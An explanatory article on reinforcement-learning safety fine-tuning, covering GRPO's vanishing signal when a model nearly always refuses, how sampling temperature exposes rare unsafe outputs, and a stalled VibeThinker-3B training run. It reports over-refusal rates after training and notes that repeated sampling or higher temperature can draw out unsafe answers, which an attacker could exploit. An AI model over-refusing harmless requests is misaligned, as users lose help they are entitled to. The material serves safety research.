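# Sampling and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for Safety Fine-Tuning

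## Why a model that refuses gives reinforcement learning little to learn from

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests while still helping with ordinary ones. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it imitates example answers. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a request, a scoring program grades them, and the training algorithm makes the better-graded answers more likely and the worse-graded ones less likely.

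Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using differences between the grades its answers receive. If every answer gets the same grade, the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another, so the grades don't change the model. A half-trained model gives both good and bad answers to the same request, so training progresses quickly. A model that refuses 999 times in a thousand gets almost entirely identical grades, which provide little to learn from, even though the one remaining answer may still be dangerous.

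### From a prompt to an update

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. In safety training, many of these are adversarial prompts, written to make a model give an unsafe output. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Sampling from those probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time produces a complete output, called a rollout. Sampling again from the same prompt usually produces a different rollout. A judge, which may be a reward model, a classifier or another language model, scores each rollout, and then an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights.

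In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) describe a typical setup in which the model generates eight rollouts per prompt and a large language model grades them from 1 to 5. The reward is higher when the output gives less assistance with a harmful request or more help with a harmless one.

The rule for adjusting the weights is much older than language models. Williams, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), gave it the name REINFORCE. In modern notation the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

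$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ its reward. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely. The number in front of it fixes how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards. The baseline $b$ is a reference level, often the average reward. As long as it does not depend on the rollout in question, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cuts down the noise.

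The expectation is over outputs that the policy itself produces. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that the algorithm therefore directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if it samples that output. Otherwise the output becomes less likely only indirectly, because raising the probability of other outputs lowers its own or because the training generalises from similar outputs.

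Much current work uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. Older algorithms trained a second large network to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, and takes the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

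with $\bar{r}$ the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. When the judge scores only finished outputs, every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. GRPO also clips each update, so that no single batch can move the policy very far.

Most versions add a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy drifts from a reference model (usually the model before reinforcement learning). The amount subtracted is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the text fluent and discourages the policy from exploiting quirks of the judge. It also discourages exploration, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) left it out.

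### One group of eight

Suppose the policy answers an adversarial prompt eight times, and the judge gives 1 to each of the seven safe outputs and 0 to the one unsafe output. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. Each safe output therefore gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.875)/0.331$, or about +0.38. The unsafe output gets $(0 - 0.875)/0.331$, or about −2.65, which is seven times as large in the opposite direction. A formula in *SPPO* (2026) gives the same figures, assigning $\sqrt{(1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}}$ to successes and $-\sqrt{\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})}$ to failures, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate.

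Now suppose that all eight outputs are refusals. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Eight unsafe outputs would also give eight zero advantages. Both are called zero-variance groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, for mathematics problems, that only the KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the policy in such a group. In safety training, this penalty can work against the goal if the reference is the model from before safety training, because it pulls the policy back towards that model.

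Zero-variance groups are common outside refusal training too. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports collapse rates of 28 to 45 percent in models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics. Across 245 training configurations, the collapse rate early in a run explained about 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. These rates include collapse on both problems that are too hard and problems that are too easy. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) offers a closer parallel to a model that always refuses. In its study of models that operate phone interfaces, the loss of variation was worst among groups whose average reward was close to 1.

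The usual reward and loss curves do not show this problem. A reward curve that is flat near its maximum looks like success, and the loss may be exactly zero or may change for reasons unrelated to reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training runs, recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the start, because a share close to one means that the batches contain almost no usable signal.

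### The arithmetic of rare failures

How often does a group contain both kinds of output? If the policy produces an unsafe output with probability $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the chance is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

a formula that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. The table works it out for groups of eight and of 64 (the size in *DeepSeekMath*), together with the number of samples that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

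| Unsafe probability | Mixed group, 8 rollouts | Mixed group, 64 rollouts | Samples for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | about 3,000 |

If a model refuses in all but 0.1 percent of its outputs, only about one in 125 groups of eight outputs contains differing rewards to learn from. The training program generates and judges roughly a thousand outputs to obtain one comparison. A group eight times as large is about eight times as likely to provide a comparison, but it also requires eight times as many outputs.

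Chen and colleagues treat the two ends of the formula differently. They consider all-unsafe groups the critical case, because the model is failing and gets no direction towards safer behaviour, and they describe all-safe groups as saturation on prompts that are already safe. This emphasis makes sense for the models they trained. Before training, one of them gave harmful outputs on 38 percent of prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set of harmful requests, and another on 57 percent. But for a model that already refuses nearly everything, "saturation" covers two different situations. Eight refusals could come from a model that never fails on a prompt or from one that fails once in a thousand tries, since the latter would still produce eight refusals 99 times in 100.

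### Why progress slows even with exact gradients

At least in the simplest model of the situation, no amount of computing power used for sampling would solve this problem.

Take a policy with just two possible outcomes, and let a single adjustable number $z$ set the probability of the unsafe one through the logistic function, $p = \text{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Williams analysed this kind of unit in 1992. With a reward of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the expected reward is $1-p$, and its gradient is

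$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = -p(1-p)$$

The gradient shrinks with the thing it is supposed to remove. And the trouble comes twice, because a step in $z$ changes $p$ only by a further factor of $p(1-p)$. Choosing the unit of time so that the learning rate is one, this gives $dp/dt = -p^2(1-p)^2$, which for small $p$ is close to $-p^2$. The solution is

$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 + p_0 t}$$

Going from 10 percent to 5 takes about 10 units of time, going from 5 to 2.5 takes 20, and the next halving takes 40. Going from 10 percent to 1 takes about 90 units, and going from 1 percent to 0.1 takes 900.

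This derivation uses the exact gradient, so it has no sampling noise. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, with exact gradients, softmax policies approach the optimum at a rate proportional to $1/t$, and that a matching lower bound rules out anything faster. The paper also proves that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, makes convergence exponentially fast. But the policy then converges to the optimum of the altered objective, which keeps some probability on every action, including the unsafe ones.

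Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a related theorem for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They showed that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its reward. This holds whether the average reward is high or low, and a similar bound holds for PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. Adam, the standard optimiser, does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little reward variation still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

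Subtracting the mean as a baseline turns eight equal rewards into eight zeros. Without a baseline, eight refusals would each push refusal up, but in the two-outcome policy each push has size $p$, the failure rate, and the expected gradient is $-p(1-p)$ with or without the baseline. The baseline changes how much of that gradient comes from each kind of sample. When $b$ equals the expected reward, the unsafe samples supply a fraction $1-p$ of the expected update. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 99 percent of the expected update comes from the 1 percent of samples that are unsafe.

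Real language models can improve faster than the two-outcome formula suggests, because a model shares its weights across outputs, so learning to avoid one failure may remove many others. Still, Zhao and colleagues saw the same general pattern in a toy experiment, where two standard algorithms cut the total probability of offensive outputs quickly at first and not much further afterwards. They trained the small model DistilGPT2 on one prompt, with outputs of at most two tokens, so that they could calculate this probability instead of estimating it.

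### What the division by the standard deviation buys

GRPO partly offsets the shrinking gradient by dividing the advantage by $\sigma$, which is small when failures are rare. In a group of eight with one odd output out, the division enlarges the advantages nearly threefold, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a factor of up to ten for groups of 64 to 128. But the division only helps when a group contains both refusals and failures, and it does nothing for a group of eight refusals. With rare failures and groups of eight, the average update is about three times larger but still proportional to $p$, so each halving of $p$ still takes twice as long as the last.

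*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. With raw rewards, the learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and peaks where half the rollouts succeed. Normalisation makes the gradient's size scale with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead, which falls off more gently. In the two-outcome model, each halving of $p$ would then take only about 1.4 times as long as the previous one. This improvement requires groups large enough to contain failures regularly, which at $p$ = 0.1 percent means thousands of rollouts per prompt.

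Graded scores usually produce an update even when all eight outputs are refusals, because the refusals will rarely earn exactly the same mark. But normalisation magnifies small differences between them. If seven refusals score 0.98 and one scores 0.97, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, just as if the eighth output had been dangerous. The update then reflects whatever the judge happened to mark down in one refusal's wording.

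### Suppressing a failure, amplifying a success

Researchers worked out most of this theory for mathematics, where a verifier checks the final answer and the rare event is a correct solution. The formulas are symmetric between success and failure, but training progresses differently depending on which one is rare. When the model finds a rare solution, the update makes that solution more likely, so later groups contain more successes and the signal grows until about half the rollouts succeed. In safety training, the rare event is a failure that training is meant to eliminate, so every successful update makes the next informative sample harder to find.

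Rare successes are also the samples that most need checking. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a group contains a single success, the part of the update that comes from successes depends entirely on that trajectory, so its peculiarities are not averaged out. Some rare successes are also flukes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* trained models on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each of three difficulty levels. The hardest problems gave the lowest average result and by far the widest spread, and some of those runs left the model worse than before training. On inspection, many of the rewarded solutions were spurious, such as a correct answer to a geometry problem with no reasoning.

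The counterpart in safety training would be a false alarm, in which the judge misreads a careful, harmless answer as unsafe. If that is the one "unsafe" output in a group of eight and the other seven are refusals, the update makes the harmless answer much less likely and the refusals more likely. As the true failure rate falls, such mistakes account for a larger share of the groups that provide any learning signal.

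### Why the last fraction of a percent matters

Whether a model that fails once in a thousand tries needs more training depends on how many queries it will face. Zhao and colleagues observe that deployment may involve billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a serious risk; a billion queries at that rate would produce about a thousand failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it serves requests at scale. Their forecasts start from the probability that each individual query produces the bad behaviour, because the highest of these probabilities matter more than the average. A failure rate of 0.1 percent across a test set may come from a few prompts that produce the behaviour quite often.

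An attacker who submits the same prompt 3,000 times has the same 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure as a trainer who samples it 3,000 times.

Crude safety training leads to over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. If the training prompts are all dangerous and the judge rewards only safety, a policy that refuses everything earns the same perfect score as one that refuses only what it should.

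Chen and colleagues measured the effect on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. After plain GRPO, one 8-billion-parameter model refused 25.6 percent of them, up from 0.4 percent before training. Two of the other three models ended at 2 percent or less, and the third at 6.4 percent. Supervised training on direct refusals did worse for all four models, with over-refusal between 32 and 50 percent. To reduce over-refusal, Chen and colleagues score harmless prompts separately, so that a safe but useless answer cannot earn the maximum score, and apply the KL penalty only to those prompts. In one ablation, these two changes reduced over-refusal from 14.4 percent to 1.2 percent.

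### Where training can intervene

Some training recipes discard uniform groups and draw more prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates, but it finds no failures that ordinary sampling would miss. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes the model's safety prior in a GRPO run as an "exploration filter", because training can reinforce only what the model consistently generates. Finding more failures requires changing how responses are generated, which can be done in four places.

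The first is the sampler. The smallest change keeps every rollout an exact draw from the policy but coordinates the draws within a group so that they overlap less. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this on reasoning tasks and matched ordinary GRPO with half the training steps. The method can help only slightly when failures are rare. If each draw is unsafe with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight is unsafe cannot exceed $8p$, however the draws are coordinated. At $p$ = 10 percent that limit is 80 percent, compared with 57 percent for independent draws, but at 0.1 percent it is 0.8 percent, which independent draws already nearly reach. Finding rare failures more often requires changing the distribution itself, either by raising the sampling temperature so that unlikely tokens come up more often, or by training a second model to find the policy's failures.

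The training program can also write the first few tokens of a response, a technique known as prefilling. Latif and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training can mostly affect those tokens. If the prefilled text starts the policy off in the middle of unsafe reasoning, the rollouts begin at a point where failure may be common and the model still has to learn to recover.

Prompts vary widely in how often they succeed, so the choice of prompt may matter more than the number of rollouts. If a prompt succeeds against the policy half the time, more than 99 percent of groups of eight rollouts will contain both successes and failures. Such prompts are hard to find once the policy has become robust to the existing collection, which is the reason to train an attacker to write new ones.

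The remaining option is to change the model's weights. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning can make the model's outputs more varied. On some of the datasets that Razin and colleagues tested, supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward that it reached after supervised training on all of them. They studied models whose outputs were uniformly poor, so the result may not transfer to models whose outputs are almost uniformly safe. Latif and colleagues changed the weights more directly by adding random noise to them, comparing the altered models' rewards, and moving the original weights towards the alterations that scored best.

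## What a higher sampling temperature does to refusals

The simplest way to see more of a model's rare failures is to make unlikely tokens come up more often. Before choosing a token, the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the sampler turns those scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the formula for language models and traces the idea to 1985 work on probabilistic models.

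At $T = 1$ the sampler draws from the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and at $T = 0$, known as greedy decoding, the sampler always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. If one token is $k$ times as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is $k^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$.

### A refusal at 999 to one

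Suppose a model can only refuse a dangerous request or comply with it, and at $T = 1$ it refuses with probability 99.9 percent. The odds of refusal are 999 to one. At $T = 1.5$ they fall to $999^{2/3}$, or about 100 to one, and at $T = 2$ to $\sqrt{999}$, or about 32 to one. The last column of the table uses Chen and colleagues' formula to calculate the share of groups of eight rollouts that contain both refusals and compliance.

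| Temperature | Chance of complying | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 22% |

At $T = 2$, more than one group in five would give the trainer a comparison.

A higher temperature moves every two-way choice towards even odds, so its effect on refusals depends heavily on how likely the model already was to comply. Going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ multiplies a 0.1 percent chance of compliance by about thirty, but raises a 10 percent chance only to 25 percent. A 50 percent chance does not change, and a 90 percent chance falls to 75 percent, so the model refuses more often on prompts that it usually answers.

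### Why real outputs depart from the example

Real models choose among roughly 100,000 tokens. Suppose the refusal token still has 99.9 percent probability at $T = 1$, but the remaining 0.1 percent is spread evenly over 100,000 other tokens instead of belonging to one. The refusal token's probability then drops to 68 percent at $T = 1.5$ and to 9 percent at $T = 2$. Real distributions lie somewhere between these extremes. Most of the tokens that gain probability are simply wrong words that lead neither to a refusal nor to a dangerous answer.

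These errors accumulate because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next. If one token in a hundred is a stray, 72 percent of 128-token outputs and 99 percent of 512-token outputs contain at least one. A model can often recover from one odd word, but after several the text tends to break down into nonsense, which researchers call degeneration.

Samplers usually guard against this by cutting off unlikely tokens. A common rule, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The cut can cancel the effect of temperature. In the two-option example, top-p at 0.95 would remove compliance even at $T = 2$, because refusal still has 97 percent of the probability. In other cases the cut is not strict enough. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9, and their detector flagged 70.5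 percent of outputs as degenerate at $T = 1.5$ and 99.97 percent at $T = 2$. They had to switch to another truncation rule to test that model.

### Refusals up to T = 1

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests were direct, without adversarial wording. He sampled responses at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

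Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label. Across seeds at a single temperature, the index averaged 0.977 at $T = 0$ and 0.942 at $T = 1$. He also measured the flip rate, which is the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label. It rose from 5.1 to 23.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.8 to 19.4 percent on average over the four models.

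A flipped prompt is very close to the mixed group that GRPO needs. But sampling at $T = 1$ uses the policy's own distribution, so these gains only restore variety that sampling below 1 had removed. Some of the flips are also noise. At $T = 0$ all five responses should be identical, yet Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text for only 17.6 percent of prompts, probably because of rounding differences in batched GPU arithmetic. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical text. Many flips involved only partial compliance. Pooled over all temperatures, 24.9 percent of prompts flipped under the three-label scheme, but 11.4 percent flipped when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

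Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13 percent, produced full compliance at least once in 20 tries. Copyright requests were by far the least stable category, and self-harm requests were the most stable. This is a little discouraging for a trainer, because much of the variety in responses appears where it is debatable whether the model should refuse.

Stability was lowest at $T = 1$, but so was the rate of full compliance, at 3.0 percent. Larsen suggests that the higher temperature may have produced less coherent text that failed to engage with the request, but he did not measure coherence. Another possible reason is that raising the temperature moves the odds of complying and refusing closer to even. In the two-option picture, a model that answers a request 60 percent of the time at $T = 1$ answers it every time under greedy decoding. If enough of the borderline prompts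 lean towards compliance, average compliance falls as the temperature rises to 1, even if the text stays coherent.

Other comparisons in this range found small effects or none. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) re-tested six models on its 440 unsafe requests and found no significant difference in refusal between greedy decoding and $T = 0.7$. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on harmless data and tested them on the same requests. The Llama-based models were more harmful on average at $T = 0.7$ than at $T = 0$, while the Mistral-based models showed no discernible effect. For Llama, the ranges across training seeds at the two temperatures overlapped considerably, so a researcher who had trained only one model might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

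### Refusals above T = 1

Latif and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, at temperatures below and above 1, with top-p at 0.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers to two sets of hazardous requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. SORRY-Bench also has its own judge, which checks whether an answer substantially fulfils the request.

| Temperature | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
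|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The unsafe rates hardly change up to $T = 1$. Two runs at the same greedy setting differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate, so the differences among the first four rows are probably noise.

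At $T = 1.3$ the judges' results move in opposite directions. The unsafe rate measured by Haiku more than doubles, while the share of answers that fulfil the request drops by nearly two thirds. One plausible explanation is that the text is starting to break up and contains harmful fragments that a strict judge flags but that rarely amount to usable help. At $T = 1.6$ no answers count as fulfilling the request, which Latif and colleagues attribute to degenerate output. However, a third judge, the classifier Llama Guard 2, measured its highest unsafe rate of the sweep on AILuminate at that temperature. Automated judges may be unreliable on text this garbled.

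Howard and colleagues dealt with this problem by handling degenerate text separately. They first ran seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts with greedy decoding. For each prompt a model refused, they then drew ten samples at each of $T = 1$, 1.5 and 2. Three judge models voted on whether each sample was a refusal.

On average, 91.9 percent of samples at $T = 2$ were still coherent refusals. The weakest result came from Qwen3.8-27B on prompts from the WildJailbreak set, where the share fell from 94.5 percent at $T = 1$ to 84.0 percent at $T = 2$. These figures exaggerate the loss because garbled outputs count as lost refusals. The share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples is a better guide for a trainer. Averaged over the seven models, it rose from 11 percent at $T = 1$ to 16 percent at $T = 1.5$ and 23 percent at $T = 2$. Some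 of those non-refusals are harmless, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts.

The increase is much smaller than in the two-option example, where the chance of at least one compliance in ten samples would rise from 1 percent to 27 percent. Truncation probably protects the firmest refusals, and the prompts that produce non-refusals are often borderline from the start. For Llama 3.1 8B at $T = 1$, about 1.3 percent of samples were not coherent refusals. If every prompt had the same risk, about 12 percent of prompts would have produced a non-refusal within ten samples, but only 3.2 percent did. Among those prompts, as many as 40 percent of samples may have been non-refusals. A trainer who could identify such prompts would get mixed groups from them without raising the temperature.

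The opening words of a response help explain why refusals tend to persist at higher temperatures. In one test set, Qwen 2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests with the same few words. At $T = 2$, 43 percent of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those used other refusal wording. Most of the rest apparently also became refusals, since only 6.6 percent of the model's $T = 2$ samples on that test set were not coherent refusals.

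### How a flat average can hide unstable prompts

Larsen's flips are compatible with the flat OLMo averages. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 prompts at either temperature. Under greedy decoding it answers five of the other ten and refuses five, while at $T = 1$ it answers each of those ten half the time. The average unsafe rate is 5 percent at both temperatures, although ten prompts have become unstable. The average measures how much harm a typical user would meet, while the flip rate is more relevant to an attacker who can retry or a training algorithm that compares rollouts.

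Howard and colleagues' measure would count the same change as a loss of safety, because it includes only the prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. The responses to those prompts can become less safe but not safer. The measure is therefore good for detecting lost refusals but unsuitable for estimating a model's overall unsafe rate.

Results agree more above $T = 1$. Coherent non-refusals became more common in all seven of Howard and colleagues' models, and the share of OLMo's responses that Haiku judged unsafe jumped at 1.3. The highest useful temperature depends on the truncation rule. With top-p at 0.9, OLMo began to lose coherence somewhere between 1 and 1.6, whereas Howard and colleagues still got mostly coherent text at 2 with stricter or better-adapted rules.

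### Keeping the refusal and the variety

Lost refusals are a defect for people who want varied output from a deployed model. Howard and colleagues address this with refusal-gated decoding, which decodes a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of the model's known refusal openings. If the tokens stop matching, the program discards them and samples a new response at the high temperature. If they keep matching, it continues greedily and returns the refusal.

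At $T = 2$, the gate raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. At least 98.1 percent of the prompts that the model did not refuse under greedy decoding went to ordinary high-temperature sampling, and the median response to them took only 2 to 4 percent longer. The gate still misses refusals with unusual openings. Depending on the model, between 1.5 and 11.9 percent of refused prompts still produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

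The method doesn't change the weights, so anyone running an open model can switch the gate off. It also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests and adds no protection when the greedy response is unsafe. In a training run, it would hide the outputs the trainer is looking for.

### Training on samples from another distribution

Using high-temperature rollouts for training raises a problem that does not arise in testing. The policy gradient is an average over outputs of the policy $\pi_\theta$, but rollouts at $T = 2$ come from a different distribution, $\pi_{\theta,T}$. The standard correction multiplies each rollout's contribution by an importance weight:

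$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta,T}(y \mid x)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta,T}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Outputs that the temperature has made too common count for less, and outputs that it has made too rare count for more.

In the two-option example at $T = 2$, each compliance gets a weight of about 1/31 and each refusal a weight of about 1.03. The expected update is the same as at $T = 1$, but the trainer sees thirty times as many failures and can estimate their rate with the same precision from about a thirtieth of the samples.

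That gain disappears in long outputs, because the weight is a product over tokens. Suppose each token in a 128-token output is a choice between a 99.9 percent option and a 0.1 percent option. At $T = 2$, only about 19 rollouts in a thousand consist entirely of the likelier tokens, but those 19 account for 88 percent of the total weight, so the other 981 hardly affect the update. At 512 tokens, such a rollout occurs about once in eight million draws, so a batch of a thousand would almost certainly miss the outputs that matter most. Capping the weights reduces the noise but biases the estimate.

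A program can avoid the mismatch by also dividing the scores by $T$ when it computes the update, which makes the tempered distribution the policy under training. But this optimises the model's behaviour at $T = 2$, and users will normally use it at a lower temperature.

One can also leave out the weights and accept the bias, which helps in the simple model with two outcomes and one adjustable number. The expected gradient becomes $-q(1-q)$ instead of $-p(1-p)$, where $q$ is the failure rate at the sampling temperature and $p$ is the failure rate at $T = 1$. With $T = 2$, cutting $p$ from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about 48 units of time, compared with about 900 for ordinary sampling.

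Real rollouts can also produce nonsense, which many safety judges would reward. The grading instructions that Latif and colleagues used for training give an answer to a harmful request the best safety grade whenever it has no substantive harmful content, so gibberish qualifies. In a group that also contains an unsafe output, a garbled answer would get a positive advantage, and the update would make such text more likely.

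The probability ratio in GRPO compares the current weights with the slightly older weights that generated the rollouts, and does not correct for temperature. In the GRPO run that Latif and colleagues report, on the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B, the program drew rollouts at $T = 0.7$ with top-p at 0.95 and computed the loss from unscaled scores, without correcting for the difference. These settings make rare failures harder to find. In the two-option example, $T = 0.7$ turns a one-in-a-thousand failure into one in 19,000, and top-p then removes it entirely. Importance weights cannot correct for this, because they apply only to outputs that the sampler produces. VibeThinker-3B failed far more often than that, so the settings would have reduced the variety of its rollouts less. Because the run used a single temperature, it does not show whether warmer rollouts would have worked better. Larsen,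 Fraser and Howard and their colleagues varied the temperature only when testing models, so their results show which outputs a trainer would find but not what a model would learn from them.

### The best temperature moves during training

Developers were already adjusting the temperature for training samples in 2023. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, describes rejection sampling, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and supervised training then imitates the best one. Meta's researchers plotted the highest reward among up to 100 samples at different temperatures, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The best temperature changed during training. For the version trained with human feedback, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when the researchers drew 10 to 100 samples. They concluded that developers need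 to readjust the temperature progressively when their computing budget is limited.

That experiment looked for the best answer in a batch, whereas safety training on a model that already refuses depends on finding the worst. The temperature probably still needs to be readjusted during training, because successful training makes refusals more likely and a fixed temperature then uncovers fewer failures. If training raises the odds of refusal from 999:1 to 9,999:1, the chance of compliance at $T = 2$ falls from 3.1 percent to 1.0 percent. Restoring it to 3.1 percent would take a temperature of about 2.7, well above the point at which Llama 3.1 8B, with its default settings, produced almost nothing but degenerate text.

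## A safety training run that stalled: VibeThinker-3B

VibeThinker-3B is an open model with three billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. Its developers started from a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained it until it rivalled much larger systems on standard reasoning tests. This training seems to have made the model less safe. On a test of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues found unsafe content in 10.5 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs and 15.4 percent of VibeThinker's. They tried to repair this with GRPO, but the unsafe rate fell only to 15.2 percent.

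A model that fails on about one response in six or seven should give GRPO plenty of failures to compare with successes. But the researchers added instructions during training that made VibeThinker behave much more like a model that always refuses.

### Thirty prompts, then a thousand

The instructions were a safety system prompt, which is text placed before the user's request. It instructed the model to decide first whether the request was safe, then refuse harmful requests and help with the rest. Latif and colleagues added it to get some safe responses to hard prompts, because a model that always fails on a prompt gives no contrast between safe and unsafe responses either. They left it out of the final test because people who download an open model may not use one.

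The researchers' first GRPO run used 30 prompts, half of them harmful, and showed no learning. They then built a set of 1,000 prompts, 800 harmful and 200 harmless. Each of the 300 training steps sampled eight responses to each of eight prompts, for a total of 19,200 rollouts. The reward for harmful requests depended mostly on the final answer, with a quarter of the weight on the visible reasoning.

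The test used 200 other harmful requests, with eight responses to each. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the complete outputs, including the reasoning. It marked 247 of the original model's 1,600 responses as unsafe, and 244 of 1,600 after GRPO. The 95 percent interval for the change in the unsafe rate runs from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.6.

The run lowered accuracy on MATH-200, a set of 200 competition problems, from 93 to 88 percent. Much of the drop came from problems the model didn't finish. The GRPO model left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the other versions.

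### Eight refusals, eighty times

Latif and colleagues think the system prompt removed the differences in reward that GRPO learns from. With the prompt in place, a harmful request can produce eight refusals with harmless reasoning, all earning the full reward. A harmless request can produce eight equally helpful answers. In both cases, every advantage in the group is zero.

A small prompt set makes this worse. With eight prompts per step, each prompt in a set of 30 comes up about 80 times in 300 steps, compared with two or three times in a set of 1,000. Once a prompt's group becomes uniform, that prompt stops contributing, and the few prompts that still give mixed groups dominate the updates.

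This account is plausible, but nobody can check it directly because Latif and colleagues did not report the share of uniform groups. The records of the 1,000-prompt run fit it only in part. The average training reward was high, at about 0.85, but the rewards within a step still had a standard deviation of about 0.33. The gradient was also usually large enough for the program to scale it down, so at least some groups must have been mixed.

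Other causes could have contributed. The learning rate was low, the run included a KL penalty, and the policy hardly moved from its starting point by the run's own measure. The training prompts were also easier than planned. The researchers wanted half of the harmful prompts to be ones that VibeThinker had answered unsafely in a single trial without the system prompt, but they found only 217 among 1,067 candidates.

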